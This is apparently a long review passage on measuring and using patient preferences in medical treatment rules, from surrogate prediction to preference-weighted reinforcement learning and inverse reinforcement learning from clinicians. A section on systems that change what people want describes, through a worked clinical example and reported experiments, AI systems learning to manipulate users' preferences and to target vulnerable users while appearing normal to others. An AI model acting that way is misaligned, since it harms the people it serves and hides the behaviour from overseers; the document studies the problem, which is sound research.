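The most troubling changes in preference are those the treatment itself causes. Corica, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Patient preferences for adjuvant radiotherapy in early breast cancer are strongly influenced*, surveyed 209 women from a trial that had randomized them to either radiotherapy during surgery or conventional external radiotherapy. The researchers asked the women how much extra risk of the cancer returning they would accept to have radiotherapy during surgery.

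| Answer | Had radiotherapy during surgery | Had external radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept the highest extra risk offered (4–6%) | 60% | 12% |
| Would not accept radiotherapy during surgery at all | 2% | 43% |

Treatments were assigned at random, so it is hard to explain this difference by the kind of woman who chooses each one. The treatments must have caused most of it. Some of the effect may come from learning, since women who had got through external radiotherapy knew they could bear it and had less reason to take a risk to avoid it. Some may come from a wish to believe they had been lucky in their treatment.

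Preferences can also begin to shift before the patient has any experience of the treatment. Earlier research had found that patients who have had chemotherapy usually view it more favourably than those who have not, yet going through it does not seem to change their preferences. Jansen, Otten and colleagues (2008), in *Stability of preferences with regard to adjuvant chemotherapy*, suggested that the shift comes after the treatment decision. If so, patients are partly coming round to a choice that they or their doctors have already made.

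Experience does not always make patients more tolerant of side effects. *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer* reports that Canadians who had experienced severe short-term side effects cared less about avoiding them. But it also cites a survey in which breast cancer patients who had received more than six courses of treatment gave side effects more importance than those who had received one.

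If a clinic judged each of two kinds of radiotherapy by the preferences of the women who had received it, both would look like the right choice. A clinic that learned its treatment policy from these preferences would partly be selecting treatments for how much they make patients approve of them. Asking before treatment avoids this, but then patients have to imagine both options. Investigators already randomize patients in sequential trials, so by asking about preferences at the start and the end, they could at least estimate how much each treatment had changed those preferences.

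### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that gave patients and their surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios and compared their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

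No surrogate could reach 100% accuracy, because patients do not always agree with their own earlier answers. Relatives' own priorities also seem to influence their predictions. In a Chinese study that the Canadian article cites, people with lung cancer placed less importance on survival than their family members or oncologists did.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler then tested a simple rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On data from an earlier study, the rule was right about 78% of the time, the same as the patients' surrogates. Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use a person's age, sex and other characteristics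 to estimate what they would choose.

Such a predictor can be accurate on average and still have a serious fault. Suppose 80 out of 100 similar patients would want a treatment. A predictor that recommends it for all of them is right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 who would refuse, and these patients most need someone who knows them because their wishes are unusual. Relatives who were right 68% of the time about both groups would be less accurate on average, but they would correctly report the wishes of about 14 of those 20.

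Brian Earp and colleagues try to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They propose training a language model on the patient's writing, such as her emails and social media posts, and on records of her past medical decisions. The model would estimate what she would choose, to help her relatives and doctors.

Consent is a problem for both kinds of predictor. A woman who wrote to her friends about a dying parent did not agree to let a hospital use her messages to decide whether to keep the woman herself alive. She could give permission in advance, but a person organized enough to do that could also write down her wishes. She might also care more about who decides than about getting the decision she would have made. Some people want their children to choose, even if the children will sometimes choose wrongly, so a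 more accurate prediction would not give them what they want.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. With only demographic details, it reached 71%. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, found weaker results when it compared people with models of them in 19 new studies. Over 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the model's averaged about 0.2. The models' answers also varied less than the people's did, so the averaging problem remained.

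These studies asked healthy people about everyday and social questions. A model could predict those answers well and still fail to predict whether a particular patient would accept a feeding tube. Hospitals could test this by comparing the model's predictions with the answers of patients who can still give them, though these patients are also predicting what they would want in a state they have never been in.

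A model may also bring in values that are not the patient's. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of growth hormone for a short child. GPT-4 recommended treatment when asked to act as the child's specialist, but recommended refusing it for the same child when asked to act as an insurance company's representative. Developers' choices of training data and raters can have similar effects, but these are harder for a relative at the bedside to notice than a sentence in the prompt.

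### Systems that can change what people want

Reward learning usually assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines the reward function R_θ by which she judges each action. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

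Suppose the function-first patient is taking duloxetine and is comfortable but inactive. Switching to exercise would give her a 50% chance of the active state and a 50% chance of the unimproved state. By her values, switching is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.675, compared with 0.65 for staying on the drug, so she should switch. But a system that manages her care could instead leave her on the drug and send her messages about how little activity matters at her age, until she comes to share the pain-first patient's values.

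| Plan | By her original values | By the values the messages give her |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to exercise | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| Stay on duloxetine and receive the messages | 0.650 | 0.800 |

If the system's reward is how she rates her health at the time, switching yields 0.675 and sending the messages yields 0.800, so the system will learn to send the messages. It can learn this without any concept of persuasion. Training strengthens whatever tends to come before high ratings, and ratings can rise because her health has improved or because she has come to want less.

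Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this incentive always appears if the system plans far enough ahead. The main condition is that the changed person can be kept more satisfied, on average over the long run, than the unchanged one. Suppose the messages annoy our patient, so that her monthly rating is 0.45 for six months before it rises to 0.80. Her rating is then 0.225 lower than it would be with exercise for the first six months, and 0.125 higher after that. A system maximizing her total ratings would therefore choose the messages over exercise only if it planned at least 17 months ahead.

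A shorter horizon only partly solves the problem, because some kinds of influence bring immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A longer horizon would help here, since the system would take the loss of trust into account.

Developers could instead change whose judgement the system tries to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a fault in each:

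| The system satisfies | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Her judgement at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Her judgement at the start | Holds her to it if she changes her mind for good reasons |
| The judgements she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her values improve, and can still lead to influence |
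| Her judgement at each moment, without altering how it develops | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Her judgement of the next step only | Leaves quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
| One judgement that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
| Every judgement she could come to hold, compared with doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The first three correspond to asking a woman about anaesthesia during, after or before labour. Standard training on human feedback may be closest to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

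The last and most cautious option allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For our patient, doing nothing means staying on duloxetine without the messages. Switching to exercise is better than that by her original values, but worse by the values the messages could give her. The rule would therefore forbid the switch because of values that she does not hold and might only ever acquire through manipulation.

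Adding her preferences to the system's description of the current state would help the system predict how she will rate each outcome, but it still would not settle whether the rating she gives now or the one she will give later should count.

Experiments with simulated users suggest that the incentive is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from such users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, which would make the problem easy to miss in average results.

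A ban on all influence would go too far, because some good treatments work by changing what people want. Acceptance and commitment therapy, one of the four treatments in the BEST trial, encourages patients to stop fighting their pain and put their effort into other things they value. If it works, a patient may give the same level of pain a higher utility afterwards, much as our patient does after the messages. Unlike with the messages, a therapist can explain this aim at the start, and the patient can refuse.

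## Building patient preferences into an adaptive treatment rule

Suppose treatment A scores 7 out of 10 for efficacy and 4 for tolerability, while treatment B scores 5 and 8. If a patient gives efficacy a preference weight of w and tolerability the remaining 1 − w, her overall scores are

A: 7w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 3w

B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

A is better for her only if w is above two thirds. With equal weights, A scores 5.5 and B scores 6.5, so a rule that weights the outcomes equally gives everyone B, including the patients for whom A is better. If patients' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, A is better for a third of them. Giving these patients B lowers their scores by 1 point on average, and by 2 points for someone who cares only about efficacy. Averaged over all patients, though, the loss is only a third of a point.

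With one decision and two treatments, a doctor could explain this and let the patient choose. In a sequence of treatments, the best first step also depends on what the patient would want later, and few patients could work that out for themselves. Statisticians have proposed several ways to work it out for them.

### Solving for every weight at once

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Daniel Lizotte, Michael Bowling and Susan Murphy present a method that finds the best regime for every possible weight in one calculation, so the weight doesn't have to be measured before the analysis.

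To see how, suppose patients start on drug C or drug D, and A and B are second treatments for those whose first treatment fails. Drug C works for half of patients, who score 8 for efficacy and 5 for tolerability and stay on it. The other half go on to A or B. Everyone on drug D scores 6 for efficacy and 7 for tolerability, and none of them needs a second treatment.

At the second decision, each treatment's score is a straight line in w, and the best available score follows whichever line is higher. It falls from 8 at w = 0 to 6 at w = 2/3, then rises to 7 at w = 1. Starting with C is worth half of this plus half of 5 + 3w, the score of patients for whom C works. Starting with D is worth 7 − w. Comparing the two for every w gives three ranges:

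| Weight on efficacy | First treatment | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | D | No second decision |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | C | B |
| Above 0.67 | C | A |

With real data, the scores come from linear regressions. The regression for a weighted score is the same weighted sum of the regressions for the separate outcomes, so the last stage doesn't need a new regression for each weight. At earlier stages, this still holds within any range of weights over which every patient's best later treatment stays the same. Larger trials and more stages produce more of these ranges, and with three outcomes the ranges become regions of a triangle.

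The trial doesn't have to collect any preference data. The patient doesn't need to know her exact preference weight, because the plan is the same at 0.75 as at 0.90. Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to schizophrenia, where drugs that reduce symptoms can cause weight gain. Someone still has to help each patient work out which part of the table applies to her, and the method assumes that her preference weight stays the same throughout treatment.

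### Inferring the weight from a questionnaire

Emily Butler and colleagues estimate the weight from a patient's answers, in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2018). Their method covers a single decision between two treatments with two outcomes. It assumes that each patient has a hidden trait V, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her weight on efficacy is Φ(V), the share of patients whose trait is lower than hers. The chance that she answers "yes" to a question depends on V through a logistic curve:

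log-odds of "yes" = α₀ + α₁V

Each question has its own α₀ and α₁, which the researchers estimate from all the patients' answers together. Some questions are much more informative than others. In a simulated questionnaire that Zhong and Wang used, increasing the trait from −1 to 1 raises the chance of a "yes" from 16% to 99% on one question, but only from 56% to 64% on another.

Bayes' rule then turns a patient's answers into an estimate of her weight. Suppose the weight is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. Before she answers, her expected weight is 0.6, so she should have treatment B. The questionnaire asks whether she would put up with drowsiness for better relief, and 80% of high-weight patients but only 30% of low-weight patients say yes. If she says yes, the probability that her weight is 0.8 rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) = 73%. Her expected weight rises to 0.69, which is just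 high enough that she should have treatment A instead.

The model's weak point is the scale of its weights, because Φ(V) is a percentile. A patient who cares more about efficacy than 80% of others gets a weight of 0.8, whatever trade-offs she would really make. Suppose everyone's true weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, so that B is best for all of them. Even if the questionnaire ranked the patients perfectly, the model would still recommend A to the third of patients who care most about efficacy. Weighting the outcomes equally for everyone would have done better. The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem.

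The choice of questions for patients also matters. For a simulation based on CATIE, an American trial of antipsychotic drugs, Butler and colleagues took ten yes/no questions from the Drug Attitude Inventory, which asks patients how they feel about their medication. A patient may dislike her drug because she cares a great deal about side effects, which is an outcome preference, or because she has had unusually bad ones, which is not.

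### Latent Utility Q-Learning

Zitovsky and colleagues extended this approach to several outcomes and any fixed number of decisions. In Latent Utility Q-Learning, the patient's outcomes form a list Y and her preference weights a list E. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Her utility is

E′Y = E₁Y₁ + E₂Y₂ + … + E_dY_d

The outcomes must be on comparable scales, with higher numbers better. The method then has four steps:

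1. Choose a response model for each preference question, giving the probability of each answer for a patient with weights E, and fit these models to everyone's answers.
2. For each patient, use Bayes' rule to find the posterior for E, meaning the probability of each set of weights given her history H, and take its average.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each outcome from the patient's history and the last treatment, a.
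4. Multiply the average weights by the predicted outcomes, add them up and choose the treatment with the highest total. Use that total as the value of reaching the last decision, and work backwards to the first.

Using the average weights is the simplest option, and Zitovsky and colleagues also describe modal and robust policies that use more of the posterior.

Step 4 depends on an assumption called sequential preference independence. Once we know a patient's history, including her answers so far, her hidden weights must tell us nothing more about which treatment she gets, how her health changes or what her final outcomes are. We can then write

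average of E′Y given H and a = (average of E given H)′ × (average of Y given H and a)

This lets researchers estimate preferences and outcomes separately, with different methods and even different software. Without the assumption, the equation can fail. Suppose that among patients with the same history, half give physical function a weight of 0.8 and half give it 0.2. Those who care more about function work harder at their exercises and reach a function score of 8, while the others reach 4. Function then contributes (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4) / 2 = 3.6 to the average utility of exercise. Multiplying the average weight by the average score gives only 0.5 × 6 = 3.0, so the method undervalues exercise.

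Randomizing treatments doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from what patients do after treatment is assigned. Zitovsky and colleagues propose collecting enough preference data that the hidden part of E no longer affects the outcomes. Nobody can check this directly, because E is hidden.

They also prove that the method approaches the best possible regime as the trial grows, provided that the errors in the estimated weights, the predicted outcomes and the values carried back from later decisions all shrink to zero. More patients will reduce the error in the weights only if the response model is right. When the researchers deliberately assumed the wrong distribution of weights in one set of simulations, increasing the number of patients from 300 to 4,800 cut this error by 7%, compared with 72% when the assumption was correct.

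### Weights that change between stages

Latent Utility Q-Learning treats a patient's weights as fixed and uses later questionnaires to estimate them better. Zhong and Wang's method, APP-RL, lets the weights change. Each stage j has an efficacy score F_j, a side-effect score S_j (higher is better) and its own weight w_j, and the method maximizes the sum over stages of

w_j F_j + (1 − w_j) S_j

The method estimates each stage's weight from that stage's questionnaire alone. It allows more than two treatments and more than two answers per question. To estimate how well a treatment works, it combines a regression for the outcome with a model of which treatments patients received. The estimate is still sound in large samples if only one of the two models is correct.

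Using each stage's own weights assumes, without argument, that the preferences a patient has at each stage are the ones that should count there. It can also reward a treatment for changing a patient's weights without improving her health, as in the earlier example of the persuasive messages. In Zhong and Wang's two-stage simulation, later preferences do depend on how well the first stage went.

The treatment rule is a decision tree that a doctor can easily read, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has had pain for five years, give duloxetine". But Zhong and Wang's trees split patients by their characteristics, not by their estimated weights. Two patients with the same characteristics and opposite priorities end up on the same branch and get the same treatment, the one with the best average preference-weighted score. If their weights were 0.9 and 0.3 in the opening example, both would get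 B. The second tree can also use a patient's utility from the first stage, which partly reflects her weights.

In simulations with 300 patients and a single choice between two treatments, the method found the best treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for Butler's method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 97% and 77%. In a two-stage version with three treatments at each stage and 1,000 patients, the method got both decisions right for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the shape of the true rule.

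However, these tests provide little evidence about how well APP-RL tailors treatment to preferences. The true rule in the single-decision comparison was a tree, which favoured APP-RL over Butler's linear models. Zhong and Wang also set up the outcomes so that the correct treatment was worth 1 point more to every patient, whatever her preference weight. A patient's priorities therefore never changed which treatment was best for her. To keep this advantage equal for all patients, they made the treatments' effects depend on the hidden preference, which violates the method's independence assumption.

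### The BEST trial

BEST, the trial of four treatments for chronic low back pain, gave Zitovsky and colleagues the design for their main simulation. According to Sperger and colleagues, it ran at twelve sites, with two treatment periods of twelve weeks and a further twelve weeks of follow-up. After the first period, patients rated how much they had changed overall, from 1 (best) to 7. The investigators combined this with the average of the three ratings of pain and its effects to decide what happened next:

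| Overall change | Average of the three ratings | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Below 4 | Keep the first treatment |
| 1–2 | 4 or above | Keep it and add another at random |
| 3–4 | Any | Add or switch, at random |
| 5–7 | Any | Switch to another at random |

Patients who started with the self-care programme could only add another treatment to it, since they could not unlearn what it had taught them. The investigators also accepted people who could not take one of the four treatments.

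They aimed for 630 patients to complete the trial. In their simulations, this gave an 81% chance of finding a regime with at least 90% of the benefit of the best one. In both the simulations and the primary analysis, the best regime is the one with the greatest average improvement in the three ratings, so the calculation doesn't show how many patients they would need to find a preference-based regime. A patient's priorities can still affect her treatment in the trial, because she decides what counts as overall improvement.

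BEST also collected three kinds of preference data. At the start and at week twelve, patients answered twelve questions, each a choice between two described scenarios, and ranked three outcomes by importance. At the end of each treatment period, they rated their satisfaction with the latest treatment from 1 to 7.

Zitovsky and colleagues give each instrument its own response model. The chance of choosing one scenario over the other follows a logistic curve, as in Butler's method. A ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of outcomes it puts in the wrong order. Satisfaction tends to rise with E′Y. Their simulation settings imply that only 32% of patients put the three outcomes in the right order at the start, and 76% at week twelve.

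The model for the choice questions doesn't use the numbers in the scenarios, though they would help to fix the scale. For example, a patient who prefers an outcome of 7 and 4 to one of 5 and 8 has shown that her weight on the first number is above two thirds. The model instead estimates a free curve for each question, as if the patient had merely agreed or disagreed with a statement. As a result, only the satisfaction ratings connect the weights to actual outcome scores.

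The registry page *The BEST Trial* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as active but no longer recruiting, so the evidence on preference-based regimes for these patients comes from simulated data.

### What the simulations found

Zitovsky and colleagues simulated 400 trials at each of five sizes. They compared their method with a rule that used equal weights, one that maximized patients' last-reported satisfaction, and one that used each patient's true weights. The table gives the average gain in utility, on a scale of 0 to 10, over the simulated trial's random assignments.

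| Rule | 300 patients | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences known | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.303 |
| Latent Utility Q-Learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| Last-reported satisfaction | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.341 |

At 600 patients, close to the size of BEST, measuring preferences added 0.006 to the gain from equal weights, and knowing them perfectly would have added 0.019. Both differences are too small for a patient to notice on a ten-point scale. The gains varied between simulated trials with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so in any one trial, chance would affect the result far more than the choice between these methods.

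The satisfaction rule did worst in small trials and best in the largest. It needs no model of the patient's weights, because she does the weighing herself when she gives her rating. But a single rating from 1 to 7 is a noisy summary, and averaging out the noise takes many patients. The rule also did badly in simulations with more stages. With 600 patients, its gain fell from 0.673 for two decisions to 0.506 for eight, while the gain from Latent Utility Q-Learning rose from 1.166 to 1.253.

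Its win at 4,800 patients is still strange. The known-preference rule, which used everyone's true weights, maximized the same quantity that the researchers used to score the rules, so no other rule should beat it by much. A lead of 0.038 is too large to be chance over 400 simulated trials. The paper's supplement nevertheless describes the known-preference rule as the best at every size.

### Why preferences added so little

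Averaging is part of the explanation. As with treatments A and B, many patients get the right treatment under equal weights, and those whose weights are close to the threshold lose little from the wrong one. The trial's rules also limit what a preference can change, because a quarter of the simulated patients had to stay on their first treatment.

But in this simulation, a rule that weights the outcomes equally should do no better than random assignment. Zitovsky and colleagues gave the final treatment opposite effects on two of the outcomes and no effect on the third. If a treatment raised the expected score for one outcome from 5 to 7, it lowered the other from 5 to 3. By their formulas, the average of the three expected scores is therefore 5 for every treatment, so equal weights give no basis for choosing one over another. Yet the equal-weight rule's reported gain at 600 patients was 0.171,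 nine tenths of the gain when preferences were known.

The published formulas and results seem inconsistent. The researchers have put their code online, so others could look for the reason. Until someone does, the small differences in the table are poor evidence of how much, if at all, measuring preferences helps.

The simulations with more stages are easier to interpret. Their treatments had no built-in conflict between outcomes, so a treatment that was good on average was often good for patients with unusual priorities too. With 600 patients and two decisions, the gain was 1.147 when outcomes were weighted equally and 1.253 when preferences were known. Latent Utility Q-Learning captured 18% of that difference. With eight decisions it captured 48%, probably because patients had answered more questions by then.

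Preferences mattered much more in Zitovsky and colleagues' version of the CATIE simulation, where reducing symptoms usually meant worse side effects. With 200 patients, close to the number they were trying to match, the results were:

| Rule | Gain in utility |
|---|---|
| True preferences known | 3.830 |
| Latent Utility Q-Learning | 3.266 |
| Equal weights | 3.024 |
| Butler's method | 2.374 |
| Last-reported satisfaction | 2.193 |

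Butler's method did worse than ignoring preferences altogether. Zitovsky and colleagues say it is less robust in small samples, but its error in estimating the weights hardly fell between 100 patients and 1,500. A more likely reason is that the simulated yes/no answers don't determine which end of the scale is which. Reversing the trait and the slope of every question leaves the model's predicted answers unchanged, but makes the patients who care most about efficacy appear to care most about side effects. In about half of the simulated trials, the method would then give people close to the opposite of what they wanted. Latent Utility Q-Learning avoids this by also using satisfaction ratings, which must rise when patients get what they value. In a real trial, researchers could set the direction by reading the questions.

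How much preferences matter in back pain depends on what the treatments do and which outcomes the researchers include. The three ratings in BEST cover pain, enjoyment of life and general activity, which probably improve together in most patients. Side effects count only if they affect one of these ratings, so a patient who hates feeling drowsy may have no way to express that preference. Differences between treatments may also be small. In the OPTIMIZE trial, no second-stage strategy did better than another at 52 weeks among patients whose first treatment had failed, according to ReachMD's *SMART Study Compares Staged Nonpharmacologic Care for Chronic Low Back Pain* (2026).

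### Quality-adjusted survival

The methods that estimate weights rely mostly on questionnaires, choice tasks and ratings. They rarely use the standard gamble or the time trade-off, so their weights aren't on a scale where death is zero, and they don't measure a patient's attitude to risk. Maximizing the average of E′Y assumes that the patient is indifferent between a certain pain score of 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. The weights also can't be applied to treatments that affect survival, because a patient who dies has no pain score at the end of the trial.

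Quality-adjusted survival solves the last problem by using utilities as the weights and time as the outcome. Under a regime d, a patient's score is

Y*(d) = u₁T₁(d) + u₂T₂(d) + …

where T₁(d) is the time she would spend in the first health state and u₁ is its utility. Time after death adds nothing. This is the QALY sum from earlier, now serving as the outcome that a treatment regime should maximize.

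Suppose an intensive cancer regime gives a patient two years with side effects, three good years and one year after relapse. A gentler regime gives her four good years and a year and a half after relapse. She assigns a utility of 0.40 to time after relapse. If she assigns 0.70 to time with side effects, the intensive regime gives her 2 × 0.70 + 3 + 0.40 = 4.8 quality-adjusted years and the gentler one gives her 4 + 1.5 × 0.40 = 4.6. If she assigns 0.50 to time with side effects, the intensive regime's total falls to 4.4. The intensive regime is better for her if that utility is above 0.60, and a time trade-off interview could show whether it is.

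Richard Gelber, Aron Goldhirsch and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called Q-TWiST, for breast cancer trials in the 1980s. It divides survival into time with side effects, time without symptoms or side effects, and time after relapse. Researchers can then chart which treatment is better for each pair of utilities, and a patient can look up the pair that matches her own preferences. Lizotte and colleagues' method does the same for a sequence of decisions.

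Many patients are still alive when a study ends, so their follow-up is incomplete. By then, those in poor health have built up less quality-adjusted time than those in good health over the same number of years. Standard survival methods assume that the time follow-up stops is unrelated to the outcome, so they give biased results when applied directly to quality-adjusted time. Hongwei Zhao and Anastasios Tsiatis corrected for this in *A consistent estimator for the distribution of quality adjusted survival time* (1997) by giving extra weight to patients with complete follow-up, to represent similar patients without it.

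Latent Utility Q-Learning could use the same formula, with a patient's utilities in place of E and the time she spends in each state in place of Y, if we drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Her answers to a standard gamble would be one more preference instrument, and the response model could allow for loss aversion and probability weighting. But the independence assumption would be harder to defend, because a patient who hates a drug's side effects may stop taking it, so her preferences would affect how long she spends in each state. Like QALYs, the sum would also ignore the order of good and bad years.

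### Different weights for different users

Suppose A and B are two styles of chatbot answer, A more thorough and B easier to read. If users' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of users prefer A. A developer who pools their comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model will find that B's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. A system that maximizes this reward will give everyone B, just as a treatment rule with equal weights does in the clinic.

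Developers have tried solutions similar to the clinical ones. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, in *Rewarded soups* (2023), train a separate copy of a model for each reward and average the copies' parameters in the proportions a user wants. Like Lizotte and colleagues' method, this serves many weights without retraining for each one, though the averaged model only approximates the best one for a given user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Sriyash Poddar and colleagues infer a hidden variable for each user from a few of that user's comparisons, much as Butler's method infers a weight from a questionnaire.

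The clinical problem is easier in one respect, because a trial measures pain and function separately and researchers only have to infer how much each patient cares about them. A chatbot's developer usually has to learn the scores for thoroughness and readability as well, and errors in those scores can be mistaken for differences between users. The independence assumption is also less plausible for chatbots, since people who want thorough answers probably ask harder questions.

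Hidden variables for users can have the same scale problem as Butler's weights. A few comparisons may show that one user cares more about thoroughness than another, but not whether the difference is large enough to justify different answers. If the model assumes that users differ more than they do, the system will treat people who want nearly the same thing as if they disagreed.

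## Inferring the objective from clinicians' decisions

Few hospitals ask patients for preference weights, but all of them record what their doctors prescribe. If doctors choose treatments with their patients' interests in mind, those records hold information about what patients value, which researchers can try to extract with inverse reinforcement learning.

In the previous section, treatment A was better than B only if the weight on efficacy, w, was above two thirds. Suppose older patients tolerate A better, so that its tolerability score is 6 for them instead of 4. Its total for them is then 6 + w, which is higher than B's 8 − 3w if w is above one half. A doctor who gives A to older patients and B to younger ones is acting as if w lies between one half and two thirds. Decisions about patients who differ in other ways would narrow the range further.

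This inference assumes that the doctor knows what each treatment does and is trying to maximize her patients' scores. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists similar assumptions for the method in general: clinicians choose nearly optimally, and a single coherent reward explains their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the choices alone cannot confirm these assumptions.

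### Taking patients off ventilators

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when intensive-care doctors take patients off a ventilator. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back, but longer ventilation brings complications and costs. The researchers started with 8,860 admissions from a public database of American hospital records and excluded patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator or died in hospital. At each step, doctors could have a patient on or off the ventilator and at one of four levels of sedation, which makes eight possible actions.

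The reward had seven weights that added up to 1. Its terms favoured stable vital signs and successful removal of the tube, and penalized removing the tube while oxygen readings were poor and having to put it back. The researchers based these terms on one hospital's guidelines and tried to learn the weights from the records.

In their first method, Yu and colleagues guessed a set of weights, computed the best policy for it and compared the resulting care with the clinicians' care, on features such as time on the ventilator. They then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The method never converged. They attributed this to the features, which also depended on patients' circumstances, shortages of intensive-care beds and doctors' personal habits.

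They then used a response model in which clinicians usually, but not always, choose the best action:

P(a in state s) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(α × Q(s, b)) over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. A higher α means clinicians make fewer mistakes. With two actions and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q-values in place of rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of weights given the clinicians' actions.

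The clinicians seemed to care more about stable heart rate and breathing than about the oxygen criteria that earlier systems had emphasized. This helps us understand how doctors work, but we learn little from it about patients' values. A patient might care most about being awake enough to recognize her family. None of the seven weights concerns that, and inverse reinforcement learning can only weight the terms that researchers give it.

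### Composite outcomes

Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, infer a patient's preference weight from a single decision between two treatments. They assume that clinicians try to maximize each patient's utility, and that their chance of success depends on the patient. With two outcomes, the method works as follows:

1. Fit regressions that predict each outcome from the patient's characteristics and treatment.
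2. Pick a possible weight between 0 and 1 and work out which treatment it makes best for each patient.
3. Compare these treatments with the ones clinicians chose, and estimate the probability that a clinician chooses the best one.
4. Repeat this for other weights, and keep the weight that makes the clinicians' choices most probable.

The weight can also vary with the patient's characteristics. There are then too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers search with a random walk.

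The method works well if clinicians are usually right. In an earlier version of the paper, Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) simulated 100 patients with a true weight of 0.25. When clinicians chose the best treatment 80% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.06. When clinicians were right 60% of the time, the average was 0.29 and the standard deviation 0.22, so a single estimate could easily be far off.

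The published paper applies the method to STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can relieve depression in these patients but may also trigger mania. The researchers used the part of the study in which clinicians prescribed as they saw fit. In a secondary analysis, they weighed depression against side effects:

| Assumption | Average weight on depression | Average chance that clinicians chose the best treatment |
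|---|---|---|
| Same weight and same accuracy for all patients | 0.601 | 0.462 |
| Same weight, accuracy varies | 0.100 | 0.472 |
| Both vary | 0.378 | 0.487 |

The first two rows differ only in how they model clinicians' mistakes, yet depression matters more than side effects in the first row and hardly matters in the second.

The last column casts doubt on the premise, because these clinicians apparently chose the better of two treatments less often than a coin toss would. In the main analysis, which weighed depression against mania, the averages were even lower, between 0.43 and 0.45. Luckett and colleagues prove that the data can determine the weights if clinicians beat a coin toss for every patient. Other conditions would also suffice, but an average below one half means that this one fails for at least some patients.

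In the simplest version of the model, where accuracy is the same for everyone, the fit depends only on how far clinicians' rate of agreement with the rule is from 50%. A rule that clinicians follow 46% of the time fits just as well as one they follow 54% of the time. The estimate of 0.462 therefore means that clinicians broke the rule more often than they followed it, even though the method identified that rule as their objective.

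The resulting treatment rules may still be good. The researchers estimated that all three rules in the table improved both depression and side effects compared with usual care, and a rule that improves both is better regardless of how the two are weighted. Patients with a history of substance abuse seemed to do worse on antidepressants, so a rule could help by not prescribing to them, which requires knowing the drugs' effects but not what patients value.

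### Doctors' priorities and patients' priorities

Even a doctor who makes no mistakes may be pursuing her own idea of a good outcome. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, tested this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin and aspirin lower the risk of stroke but cause bleeding. The researchers interviewed 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. They asked how many strokes a drug would have to prevent to be worth taking, and how many extra bleeds would be acceptable. The average answers, per 100 patients over two years, were:

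| Threshold | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes prevented to justify warfarin | 1.8 | 2.5 |
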